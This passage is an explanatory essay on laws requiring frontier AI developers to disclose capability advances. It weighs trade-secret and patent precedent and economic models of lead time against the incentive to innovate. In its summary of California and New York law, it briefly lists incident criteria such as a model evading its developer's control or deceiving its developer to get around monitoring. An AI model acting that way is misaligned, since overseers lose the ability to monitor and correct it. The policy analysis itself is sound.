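# Mandatory Disclosure of AI Capability Advances, Trade Secrecy and the Incentive to Improve AI Systems

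## What patents, trade secrets and AI capability reports reveal

Mandatory disclosure of AI capability advances requires developers of the most advanced AI systems to report what those systems can do or how fast they are improving. A *capability report* gives this information without the method behind the result. A *method disclosure* also includes the method (the developer's training techniques, data or code). California and New York have passed laws in this area. A common objection to such rules is that developers who must report their progress help their rivals, earn less from their advances, and so have less reason to work on new ones.

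Most of the evidence comes from patents and trade secrets, where economists and judges have argued over much the same objection for decades. Whether that evidence applies to AI depends first on what each arrangement makes public.

### The patent bargain

A patent is a temporary right to stop others from using an invention. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights* lets the holder exclude others from making, using, selling or importing the invention until 20 years after the application date. The right holds even against someone who invented the same thing independently.

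A patent applicant must explain the invention in "full, clear, concise and exact terms", so that a person skilled in the field could make and use it. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) quotes this rule and calls the exchange of disclosure for patent rights a grand bargain. Courts enforce the rule. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Amgen, a drugmaker that had claimed a whole class of antibodies. Its opponent had argued that the instructions for generating more of the antibodies amounted to little more than trial and error, and the Court agreed that Amgen had not taught skilled readers to make everything it claimed. By that standard, an application that only announced a model's ability to write good software would fail.

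Governments want the description because other firms can then avoid repeating the research, may learn something useful from it, and can copy the invention quickly once the patent expires (Hall, Helmers and colleagues, 2014, *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property*). Thomas Edison's light bulb patent, for example, revealed ways of making incandescent filaments that other inventors built on (Hegde and colleagues). Readers can learn from a patent long before they may lawfully use what it covers. Since the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, most US applications have become public 18 months after filing, often before the patent office has decided whether to grant a patent. An inventor who gets the patent can later claim a reasonable royalty from anyone who knew of the published application and used substantially the same invention between publication and grant.

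### Trade secrecy and *Kewanee v. Bicron*

A trade secret requires no application or description and has no expiry date. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers almost any business or technical information that meets two conditions, and a developer's unreleased training code easily qualifies. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

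Trade secret protection is limited, though. The law punishes theft, bribery and breach of confidence, but it allows people to reverse engineer a product (work out how it was made by studying it) or discover the secret themselves. A rival that develops the same training technique on its own a month later owes nothing. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that a trade secret ceases to exist once the public knows it.

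All this seems to undercut the patent bargain, because inventors have less reason to publish if the courts will protect them when they stay silent. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this problem in 1974, in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* Harshaw Chemical, a division of Kewanee, made synthetic crystals for detecting ionizing radiation. It began its research in 1949 with a crystal less than two inches across. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody had done before. Several employees who had signed agreements not to disclose its secrets then left to form or join a competitor, Bicron. Bicron started up in August 1969 and had grown its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970, so it took eight months to do what had taken Harshaw 17 years.

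A trial court barred the former employees from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 trade secrets that Harshaw claimed. An appeals court reversed. It held that Ohio could not protect patentable kinds of processes as trade secrets once Harshaw had used them commercially for over a year, when federal law no longer allowed a patent on them. The Supreme Court restored the trial court's order by six votes to two.

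Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, considered how much disclosure the public loses because trade secret law exists. He thought it loses hardly any for inventions that cannot qualify for a patent, since their owners have no reason to apply. Where an owner is unsure whether an invention qualifies, he expected that abolishing trade secrecy would lead to some good applications but also many bad ones, some of which would be granted as invalid patents. He also argued that firms without legal protection would spend more on security, confine knowledge to a few trusted people and stop licensing their processes. For inventions that plainly deserve a patent, he thought the chance of an inventor choosing secrecy instead was "remote indeed", because patent law is a barrier while trade secret law "functions relatively as a sieve".

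Not all of Burger's colleagues believed his prediction. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces the other two opinions along with his. Justice Douglas, dissenting with Justice Brennan, pointed out that Harshaw had won an injunction with no time limit without disclosing anything, whereas a patent would have lasted 17 years (the term at the time) and required full disclosure. Justice Marshall also doubted Burger's prediction, because a secret can outlast any patent. He still voted with the majority because he read the patent statutes as an offer to inventors that was not meant to punish those who declined it.

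On the facts, Marshall and Douglas seem closer to right than Burger. Hall and colleagues report that only about 4% of British firms that do research and say they have innovated apply for a patent. That figure alone doesn't refute Burger, because many innovations can't be patented or aren't worth the fee. But Hall and colleagues also cite DuPont, which kept parts of its Kevlar production process as trade secrets, and conclude that firms choose secrecy even for high-tech products they could patent. Software companies also rate secrecy above patents. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*, which covers US firms that performed or funded research in 2022, 45.0% of software publishers rated trade secrets very important, compared with 16.2% for ordinary ("utility") patents.

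Even so, Congress never overrode *Kewanee*. In 2016 it strengthened trade secret protection by giving owners a civil claim in federal court, though IPWatchdog's *Back When the Supreme Court Got It Right On IP* (2024) describes that step as less consequential than the ruling. US law lets patents and secrets coexist because inventors can choose whether to publish. Under an AI reporting mandate, a developer can avoid disclosure only by staying out of the market, and it gets no exclusive right for complying.

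### Some terms from economics

Suppose a developer finds a cheaper way to train models that write software, and its rivals need nine months to match it. Those nine months are its *lead time*. In the surveys that Hall and colleagues review, firms tend to rate lead time above patents and secrecy as a way to profit from research.

*Appropriability* is the degree to which a firm captures the value it creates when it innovates, in the definition that Ceccagnoli gives. If the cheaper training method is worth $1 billion in all, and the developer keeps $300 million while customers and imitators enjoy the rest, its appropriability is 30%. The worry goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow: once knowledge exists, it is hard to stop others from using it for a fraction of what it cost to produce. (The fraction varies. Imitation can be expensive even for a firm that has the relevant knowledge.)

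*Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?* (Valentine, 2019) distinguishes two flows of knowledge. *Spill-out* runs from a firm to its rivals, as when an engineer who knows the firm's cheaper method takes a job with a competitor. *Spill-in* runs from rivals to the firm, as when the firm uses a competitor's paper on filtering training data to improve its own filters. A disclosure rule that binds every firm increases both.

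*Follow-on innovation* is later work that builds on an earlier advance. For example, another company might adapt the cheaper method to models that design chips, which the original developer may have wanted to do itself. Valentine makes this point about patents, arguing that disclosure reduces the holder's lead in developing what comes next, even though the patent covers the invention itself.

### What a report contains, who reads it and when

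A mandate can require a developer to disclose that a capability exists, how strong it is, and how it was achieved. Harshaw's crystals show that people can know the first two without knowing the third. Anyone who came across a 17-inch crystal knew that growing one was possible and could measure it, but the people who could grow another in eight months had worked in Harshaw's plant.

Just knowing that a capability exists is useful to a rival. Burger remarked in *Kewanee* that an invention in public use alerts competitors that a solution exists, and that they may then make an extra effort to find it. *Pursuit* is a rival's decision to speed up its research after learning of another firm's progress. Knowing how strong the capability is adds to the information's value. A rival would find it interesting that a competitor's model can sometimes complete a week-long programming project, but would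 face an urgent commercial problem if the model nearly always succeeded, though it would not know how to respond in either case.

Knowing the method behind an advance is what saves a rival work, and a company can disclose that method in more or less detail. Hattingh, discussing a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI against a Californian law on training data, observes that a company could disclose that it filters its datasets without revealing a novel rule for filtering them. He adds that courts accept claims of trade secrecy more readily for such technical detail than for general statements. But even a general statement, such as "We got this from a longer final stage of training", could spare a competitor months of looking in the wrong place without explaining how the training was done.

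The effect of a capability report depends on who receives it. A *public report* also reaches competitors. A *confidential report* goes only to a government body, or to an outside evaluator under a duty of secrecy. Under trade secret law, an owner who shares a secret in confidence does not lose it. The patent system also allows confidential disclosure through secrecy orders, under which officials hold the full method and the public sees nothing. According to the National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026), about 6,500 US patents were under secrecy orders at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, for reasons such as national security and export control.

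How much lead time a developer could lose depends on when it discloses. A detailed account of a training method does its developer little harm once every rival has caught up, but could do a great deal of harm the week after the discovery.

Four kinds of document fall at quite different places on this grid. A *system card*, which a developer publishes alongside a new model, gives test results and describes the model's risks. In the confidential filing in the table, a developer tells a government office how much of its research its AI systems now carry out and how much this speeds up the work. A training recipe describes a model's training in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it.

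| Document | Shows that the capability exists | Shows how strong it is | Shows how the developer achieved it | Readers and timing | Exclusive right in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent application | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, in enough detail to repeat | Everyone, usually 18 months after filing | Yes, if the office grants the patent |
| System card | Yes | Yes, mostly as test results | Little | Everyone, usually at release | No |
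| Confidential filing on AI-automated research | Yes | Yes | Little, unless the office asks | A government office, possibly before release | No |
| Published training recipe | Yes | Usually | Yes | Everyone, on publication | No |

A developer that publishes its training recipe discloses its method, as a patent applicant does, but without getting a patent in return. The economic objection to mandatory disclosure is therefore strongest against a law that requires developers to publish their recipes. Rivals can learn from a system card what capabilities to aim for, but not how to achieve them. They learn nothing from a confidential filing unless it leaks, but a leak could matter a good deal, because learning that automated research had doubled one laboratory's pace would give the others a strong reason to automate theirs.

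### Whose effort?

People who say that disclosure weakens "the incentive to innovate" may mean the reporting firm's effort, its rivals' effort, or the industry's overall progress. One of these can increase while another decreases.

Mandatory disclosure can affect a firm before it has anything to report, because managers who expect to disclose a project's results may invest less in it or never start it. Knowledge spilling out to rivals discourages investment, while knowledge spilling in from them encourages it, and Valentine treats the net result for patents as an empirical question. Rivals may increase their own research effort to catch up, or because borrowed knowledge makes research cheaper. They may reduce it if the leader looks too far ahead to catch or if waiting to copy costs less than inventing.

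The effect on total innovation across the industry is even harder to determine. In Hegde and colleagues' theoretical model, earlier publication can raise total innovation, lower it or leave it unchanged, because better information cuts the cost of inventing while free-riding by later inventors cuts the reward. The reporting firm's own return is also a poor guide to the total benefit. Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues cite a 2013 estimate that research is worth two to three times as much to society as to the firms that pay for it, because of spillovers. They add that those spillovers begin only with public disclosure, but this is too strong, since knowledge can also spread when employees leave for a competitor, as happened at Harshaw.

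Suppose a leading developer employs 100 researchers and two rivals employ 50 each. After a reporting law takes effect, the leader cuts back to 90 and each rival, alarmed by the reports, expands to 60. The leader's research effort has fallen by 10% and its rivals' has risen by 20%, so the total has grown from 200 researchers to 210. An economist who looked only at the leader's staff would conclude that the law had reduced research, even though the total had increased. Progress at the frontier could still slow down if the 20 extra researchers spend their time rediscovering what the leader already knows, or speed up if the reports steer them away from a dead end.

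## What AI disclosure laws require and what developers may withhold

Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a disclosure law, and all three states use nearly the same definition of who must report. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on these companies. None of the three states would require them to report on a model trained with less computing than the threshold, even if it set a new record.

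### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the first of these laws, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* describing how it decides whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe and what it does if they could. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models.

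"Catastrophic risk" covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. So a developer has to summarize the results of testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. It doesn't have to report that the same model proves theorems twice as well as the last one, or that the model now does half of the company's research, unless the developer's own risk assessment covers this.

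SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to outsiders. Giving it to a contractor mainly for development or testing doesn't count. A model that a company uses only internally therefore needs no transparency report, however capable it is. The law also doesn't require developers to explain how they trained a model. The framework describes only methods for safety and security, such as how the developer uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

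New York's RAISE Act began as a different bill. Lawmakers then replaced its contents with a text close to California's, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. (Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An incident report can therefore reveal a capability, but only to officials.)

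New York also set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and this may be the larger difference. The office can write rules, and the act allows it to consider further "reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could conceivably ask for more about capabilities without a new statute. The office is still small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that by mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers and the state's attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026) describes a proposal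 to strengthen the law with independent audits, closer scrutiny of model development and possibly limits on computing power.

Illinois has already enacted an audit requirement in SB 315. The governor signed the bill on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the same kinds of document as California's. From 2028, when the duty to publish a framework also begins, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance.

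### The EU code of practice

The European Union asks developers for much more information, but mostly in confidence. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risk" from their most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is in this group. In July 2025 the European Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

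A signatory gives the EU's AI Office its safety framework and, normally by the time it releases a model, a *model report*. The report describes the model's architecture and capabilities, how the developer trained it and on what data, and how it differs from the developer's earlier models. It also covers the model's use in developing or testing other models. The developer publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

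The AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it generally does not cover models they use only internally.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | In use since 2025; fines under the AI Act possible since August 2026 |
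| Capability levels | Results of catastrophic-risk assessments, summarized publicly at release | As California | As California | Described to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
| Models used only internally | Confidential summary of any risk assessment, usually quarterly | As California | As California | Mostly outside the AI Act |
| Training methods | No | No | No | Outlined to the AI Office |
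| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined $300 million in Europe, while California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million. If such a company believed that a report would lose it a month of lead time, it might prefer to pay the fine, though repeated violations would add up, and so would the bad publicity.

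### Redactions and who checks them

All three state laws let a developer redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

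California's SB 53 doesn't require any official to review redactions, and it gives no official the right to see the redacted text on request. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and could presumably argue that a fully redacted one doesn't comply, but would first need a reason to be suspicious. An employee might supply that reason, since SB 53 protects staff who handle critical safety risks if they report a violation.

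New York's act has no such protection for whistleblowers. An earlier draft let officials request the unredacted text, according to *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), but the final version does not. The new office could restore some of this access by rule, because it can require developers to send it their frameworks.

The Illinois auditor can read everything, including the unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. Since the audit covers the redaction rules as well as the developer's other duties, an auditor could object to a redaction that protects nothing. Hattingh, writing about an earlier draft, doubts that this will do much in unclear cases, because the developer picks the auditor and the auditor's job is far broader than judging trade secrets. Oddly,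 the final text lets state officials ask for the auditor's report but lets the developer redact the copy it gives them.

Hattingh's main criticism is that developers could comply fully with these laws and still tell the public very little. Some redactions would be legitimate. If a competitor could reproduce an unusually efficient safety test from the basic idea alone, the developer might have to remove the whole description to keep the secret. But developers would also have reason to call embarrassing results trade secrets, since the legal definition is broad and often nobody knows whether information meets it until a court decides.

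Hattingh points out that even the fact that a developer has reached a certain capability could be a trade secret, if the company keeps it quiet and rivals would gain from knowing. This argument is weak for a released model, because anyone with an account can test what the model does. It is much stronger for an unreleased model, but the state laws don't require a public report on those.

He suggests that developers no longer be allowed to withhold a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, and that the attorney general have a procedure for challenging redactions. Federal law already has similar rules for companies that handle hazardous chemicals, and it also lets members of the public petition for a challenge.

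He seems right about California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose evidence and empowering government to verify it. So far, the law relies on trust alone for redactions. The redaction clause makes these laws less useful as a source of public information, but it also weakens the economic case against them, because a developer that can remove its trade secrets from a report with little risk of objection has little to fear from rivals who read it.

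### AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

Another Californian law, AB 2013, has no exception for trade secrets. Since January 1, 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary covers where the datasets came from, why and how the developer collected and processed them, what kinds of data they contain and on what scale, and whether they include personal information or other people's intellectual property. The law reaches back to models released since the start of 2022. It is the only one of the American laws described here that makes developers publish part of their training method, if only in outline. (The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training content.)

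OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries. xAI sued the state, arguing that the law violates free speech, is too vague to follow and, above all, takes its property. The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and a trade secret can count as property. xAI says its trade secret is its judgment about which datasets to use and how to use them.

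The bolder of the two property claims Hattingh distinguishes is that California has taken the secrets outright, as it would take a company's land by building a road across it. He knows of no case in which anyone has won such a claim over a trade secret. xAI would have to show that the summary itself reveals the secret, rather than just giving rivals clues.

The more conventional claim is that the law reduces the value of the secrets so much that it amounts to a taking. Courts assess this claim by weighing the economic harm, the purpose of the government's action, and whether the owner had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that it could keep the information to itself. xAI argued that it had no reason to foresee the law when it did the work, and that the public would neither understand the details nor find them interesting. Hattingh answers that researchers could use them to judge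 whether someone might have planted harmful material in the data, or whether a model had seen the test questions before it was tested. He concedes that a report to regulators alone might meet some of these needs.

The expectation test comes largely from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide in the United States had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency. From 1972 to 1978, federal law guaranteed the confidentiality of any data an applicant marked as a trade secret. Congress then allowed the agency to publish health and safety data, and Monsanto sued. The Supreme Court agreed that Monsanto's trade secrets were property, but held that publication could be a taking only for data submitted under the guarantee. The government had made no such guarantee before 1972, and Monsanto submitted its later data knowing the new terms, in exchange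 for permission to sell its products.

The Court left the law in force and told Monsanto to seek compensation from the government, although Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of the law. An AI developer that wins a takings case may likewise get money for its secret without being able to keep it.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is more helpful to xAI. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give the state a list of the ingredients in each brand, and the state could publish the lists if this might reduce risks to public health. The state had never promised secrecy, but a federal appeals court blocked the law, finding that the companies could reasonably expect to keep their recipes secret because American law had long allowed them to. The lead opinion also rejected the idea that Massachusetts was offering a fair exchange, as the pesticide agency had, reasoning that permission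 to sell a lawful product was not a special benefit for which a state could demand a company's secrets.

That last point weakens any argument by California that developers accept disclosure as a condition of doing business there. The argument is weaker still for models released before the law existed, since a developer that did business in the state in 2023 can't undo that choice to avoid disclosure. On the other hand, a list of every ingredient in a cigarette is much closer to a recipe than a summary of training data is. A comparable law would require xAI to disclose the exact mixture of datasets behind each of its models.

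In March 2026 a federal district court in California refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues. The judge found that xAI had described its datasets and methods only in general terms and had not identified a particular trade secret that the law would force it to reveal. He also rejected the claim that consumers could do nothing useful with the information. xAI has appealed. The ruling is only a preliminary view of who is likely to win, and it does not decide what would happen if a developer identified a specific secret that publishing a summary would destroy.

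SB 53 and the laws modeled on it are safer from a takings challenge because developers can redact their trade secrets. Hattingh worries that if takings law protects what companies reasonably expect, letting them withhold every trade secret for years will lead them to expect that secrecy to continue. A legislature that later wanted to publish some of that information, perhaps after an accident, might have to pay for it or lose in court. This is speculative because a clause allowing redactions is a weaker assurance than the promise in *Monsanto*, although the tobacco companies won without any promise.

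### Capabilities still in development

None of these laws adopted the most direct proposal for reporting advances. In October 2024, *Time* published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* by Dean Ball, a policy analyst generally wary of AI regulation, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher worried about catastrophe. They proposed that the public should learn when a leading laboratory first observes a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan, even if the model is still in development. They also wanted laboratories to publish their risk assessments and the goals and behavior they train their models to have, and to protect whistleblowers.

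Legislators took up the last two ideas. California and Illinois protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, and all three states require developers to publish at least summaries of their risk assessments. No state requires developers to publish their training goals, although several developers do so voluntarily. The proposal on new capabilities survives only in a much weaker form, as the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. Developers send these to a state office on a schedule, rather than telling the public when they discover a capability, and the summaries cover risk assessments rather than the capabilities themselves. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list AI that fully automates AI research among the problems California still has to address.

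No current rule requires a developer to publish an advance when it happens. Suppose that in March a laboratory's newest model learns to design and run experiments without human help, and the laboratory uses it only internally until releasing it in September. California might receive a confidential summary in the meantime, if the laboratory had assessed the model for catastrophic risk. The laboratory would not have to tell the public anything about the model until September, when it would have to publish a summary of that assessment, with any trade secrets removed, and an outline of the training data.

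## The case that forced publication weakens the incentive to improve

If a state required the laboratory to publish its advance in March, six months before release, critics of mandatory disclosure would worry mainly about the effect on its next model. They argue that a developer earns much of its return on an advance while it is ahead of its rivals, that publication shortens this lead, and that managers foresee this and invest less. On this view, rivals and customers would gain from each published advance, but developers would make fewer of them.

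### How firms profit from research

Two large surveys of American manufacturers support the claim that the returns to innovation come from being ahead. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business to rate ways of protecting a new product or process, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, heard from 1,478 research laboratories in 1994. They asked what percentage of the laboratories' recent innovations each method had effectively protected, and left the smallest firms out of their averages.

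| Way of protecting an innovation | Levin and colleagues, products (1–7) | Levin and colleagues, processes (1–7) | Cohen and colleagues, products | Cohen and colleagues, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Patents, to prevent copying | 4.33 | 3.52 | 34.8% | 23.3% |
| Sales and service | 5.59 | 4.55 | 42.7% | 30.7% |

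Lead time ranks above patents in every column, and secrecy ranks above them in every column except products in the older survey. Levin and colleagues explain that a firm wants customers to see and use a new product, which lets rivals examine it too.

Secrecy seems to have become more important between the surveys, though Cohen and colleagues don't know why. They matched 33 industries across the two surveys, using only the large firms from their own. Secrecy didn't rank first or second as a way to protect products in any of these industries in the earlier survey, but it did in 24 of them in 1994. They also asked each laboratory about the last invention it had decided not to patent, and 24% said their main reason was the information a patent would disclose. One chemical company executive wondered whether a patent would "teach our competitors and give the shop away".

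These figures count innovations rather than money, so a firm might protect only a tenth of its innovations with patents and still earn most of its profit from that tenth. Neither survey covered companies that only write software, and Japanese managers who answered the same questions as Cohen's respondents rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods. The bottom row of the table also counts against the critics. For products, managers in the older survey rated sales and service above even lead time, and a firm doesn't lose its sales staff when it publishes a report. An AI developer with a popular app and long contracts with businesses would keep some of its income after rivals had caught up.

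### How much lead time a report would cost

A released AI model is like a product in these surveys, since anyone can test it, while the training behind it is like a process, which manufacturers protect mainly through secrecy. Levin and colleagues found that managers who rated secrecy highly for processes also tended to rate lead time highly. This fits the critics' claim that secrecy keeps a firm ahead, though a correlation between ratings can't prove it.

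A law that made developers publish their training methods would clearly shorten their leads over rivals, while a report on a released model would barely affect them. The effect of a public report on a model that is still internal is harder to judge, because it would shorten the developer's lead only if rivals reacted to the news.

Disclosure might encourage or discourage rivals' research. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, model a leading firm that can announce a pending patent without giving any technical details. A follower then decides whether to research its own version. If the two firms' projects are similar, the leader's success makes the follower more confident that it can succeed too, and it may start work. If the projects are less similar, the announcement encourages the follower less, and the risk of infringing the leader's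 patent can deter it. In their data on American press releases, firms announced pending patents more often in industries where companies' products were less alike, as the model predicts.

Frontier AI developers seem closer to the case in which an announcement encourages the follower, because they train broadly similar models with similar techniques and a capability report comes with no patent to deter rivals. So a report on an internal model could well shorten its developer's lead, but by less than disclosing the method would.

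### From a shorter lead to less effort

A small model shows how a shorter lead could reduce research. A firm chooses the probability *e* that a project succeeds. A higher probability costs more, and the total cost is (*c*/2)*e*², so each further increase in *e* is more expensive than the last. If the project succeeds, the firm earns *m* for each month that it stays ahead, for *T* months, plus a residual *R* that it earns even after rivals catch up. Its expected profit is

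*e*(*mT* + *R*) − (*c*/2)*e*².

Raising *e* slightly adds *mT* + *R* to the expected return for each unit of probability, and adds *ce* to the cost. The firm does best where the two are equal, which gives

*e*\* = (*mT* + *R*)/*c*.

Suppose a lead is worth $50 million a month and lasts 10 months, the residual is $300 million, and *c* is $1,600 million. Success is then worth $800 million, and the firm chooses a 50% chance of it. If publication cuts the lead to six months, success is worth $600 million and the firm chooses a 37.5% chance. Its research spending falls proportionally more, from $200 million to $112.5 million, because the firm gives up the most expensive part of its effort. A capability report that shortened the lead by only one month would reduce the chance of success to about 47%.

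These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that the damage depends on how much of the return comes from the lead. Another firm might also value success at $800 million, but earn only $10 million a month from being ahead and $700 million regardless. Losing four months would lower its chosen probability of success from 50% to 47.5%. In practice, *T* and *R* are hard to separate. Cohen and colleagues found that industries that relied on lead time also tended to rely on sales, service and manufacturing, perhaps because arriving early gives a firm time to win customers and keep them. If so, a shorter lead would also reduce the residual, and the first firm would cut its effort by more than a quarter.

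Disclosure could also raise *R*. In *Disclosure, Co-opetition, and Disruptive Investment*, Boot and Vladimirov (2021) say the prevailing theory is that disclosure makes firms lose their competitive edge. They call the evidence for it mixed and offer a model that can give the opposite result. When large firms have to publish truthful information about their business, each can check more easily that the others aren't competing too hard. This lets them keep their profits up without an explicit agreement, even on a new technology that rivals have already matched. Higher profits make it easier to raise money for risky projects.

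In the example above, *R* would have to rise from $300 million to $500 million to make up for the four lost months. A capability report seems unlikely to raise it that much, since it contains little about prices or customers, which firms would need to know about to avoid competing. Any gain of this kind would also come partly at customers' expense.

The effort model covers a single advance by a single firm. It leaves out the firm's next project and what the firm learns from its rivals' reports, which could make its own research cheaper. A developer that loses its lead after six months rather than ten may have more reason to start working on its next advance early, so shorter leads could make projects smaller without reducing their number.

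The model also assumes that managers foresee the disclosure and can't avoid it. The laboratories that gave disclosure as their main reason not to patent clearly foresaw it, but they could avoid it by keeping their inventions secret, so they didn't have to stop inventing. A strict mandate would remove that option, and cutting research would be one of the few responses left to a manager who disliked the disclosure. The American state laws aren't that strict, because developers can redact their trade secrets. How firms responded when the AIPA made most patent applications public is a more direct test of whether they would cut back.

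### What firms disclose when they have a choice

Firms publish some of their good news voluntarily, and we can infer something about what disclosure costs them from which news they withhold. The economist Robert Verrecchia gave the standard account of this choice in 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) explains Verrecchia's model step by step.

A manager knows something about the firm's value that investors don't, and wants the share price to be as high as possible. If disclosure does the firm no harm, the manager always discloses. A firm with excellent news reveals it so that investors don't mistake it for an average firm. Investors then value the silent firms less, so those with fairly good news disclose it too, and so on down to the worst. Verrecchia added a *proprietary cost*, the harm a firm suffers when competitors or others use what it has disclosed. A silent firm may then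 have bad news, or good news that isn't good enough to outweigh this harm. The greater the harm, the better the news has to be before the manager discloses it.

A simplified version of Verrecchia's model shows what a mandate would change. Verrecchia assumed that firms' values follow a bell curve, but suppose instead that a firm is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $1 billion, and that disclosure costs it $100 million. If every firm worth less than some threshold stays silent, investors will value a silent firm at half the threshold. A firm exactly at the threshold gets the same price whether or not it discloses, so the threshold minus $100 million must equal half the threshold, which makes the threshold $200 million. The 80% of firms worth more than this disclose voluntarily. A mandate affects only the other 20%, each of which would have to bear the $100 million cost,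 so the average cost across all firms is $20 million.

If disclosure costs a firm $200 million, the threshold rises to $400 million and 40% of firms stay silent when disclosure is voluntary. A mandate then costs an average of $80 million per firm. Doubling the proprietary cost quadruples the average cost of the mandate, because more firms would have stayed silent and each of them loses more.

AI developers published test results for new models before any state required it, but the leading American laboratories mostly keep their training recipes secret. On Verrecchia's account, this suggests that they expect little harm from revealing a released model's capabilities and a great deal from revealing their methods. Zhu notes that proprietary costs may fall over time, which could help explain why some companies report late.

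The theory has two weaknesses as support for the critics. In its basic form, disclosure costs the same however good the news is, whereas an AI developer probably has most to lose by revealing its biggest advances. The theory also leaves out the decision about how much research to do, because the manager just receives the news. It explains why firms would object to a mandate, but predicting that they would do less research requires something like the effort model, with the proprietary cost subtracted from the value of success.

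### Racing firms that hide breakthroughs

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) does include the decision to do research. Two firms compete to be first with a new product, such as a vaccine, and the winner takes the whole prize. Each can build the product with an old technology or first research a faster one. Neither can see whether the other has found the new technology. A firm that finds it can patent it and license it to its rival for a fee, or keep it secret and use it alone.

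Patenting a discovery has a drawback for the firm, because its rival learns of the discovery. A rival that doesn't know about it may go on searching for a technology that the firm already has. A rival that does know may do better to stop searching and build the product the old way, and having this alternative lets it refuse a high licence fee. Kim and Poggi find that firms hide their discoveries when the prize is large and the law strongly protects a firm that was already using a technology in secret when someone else patented it.

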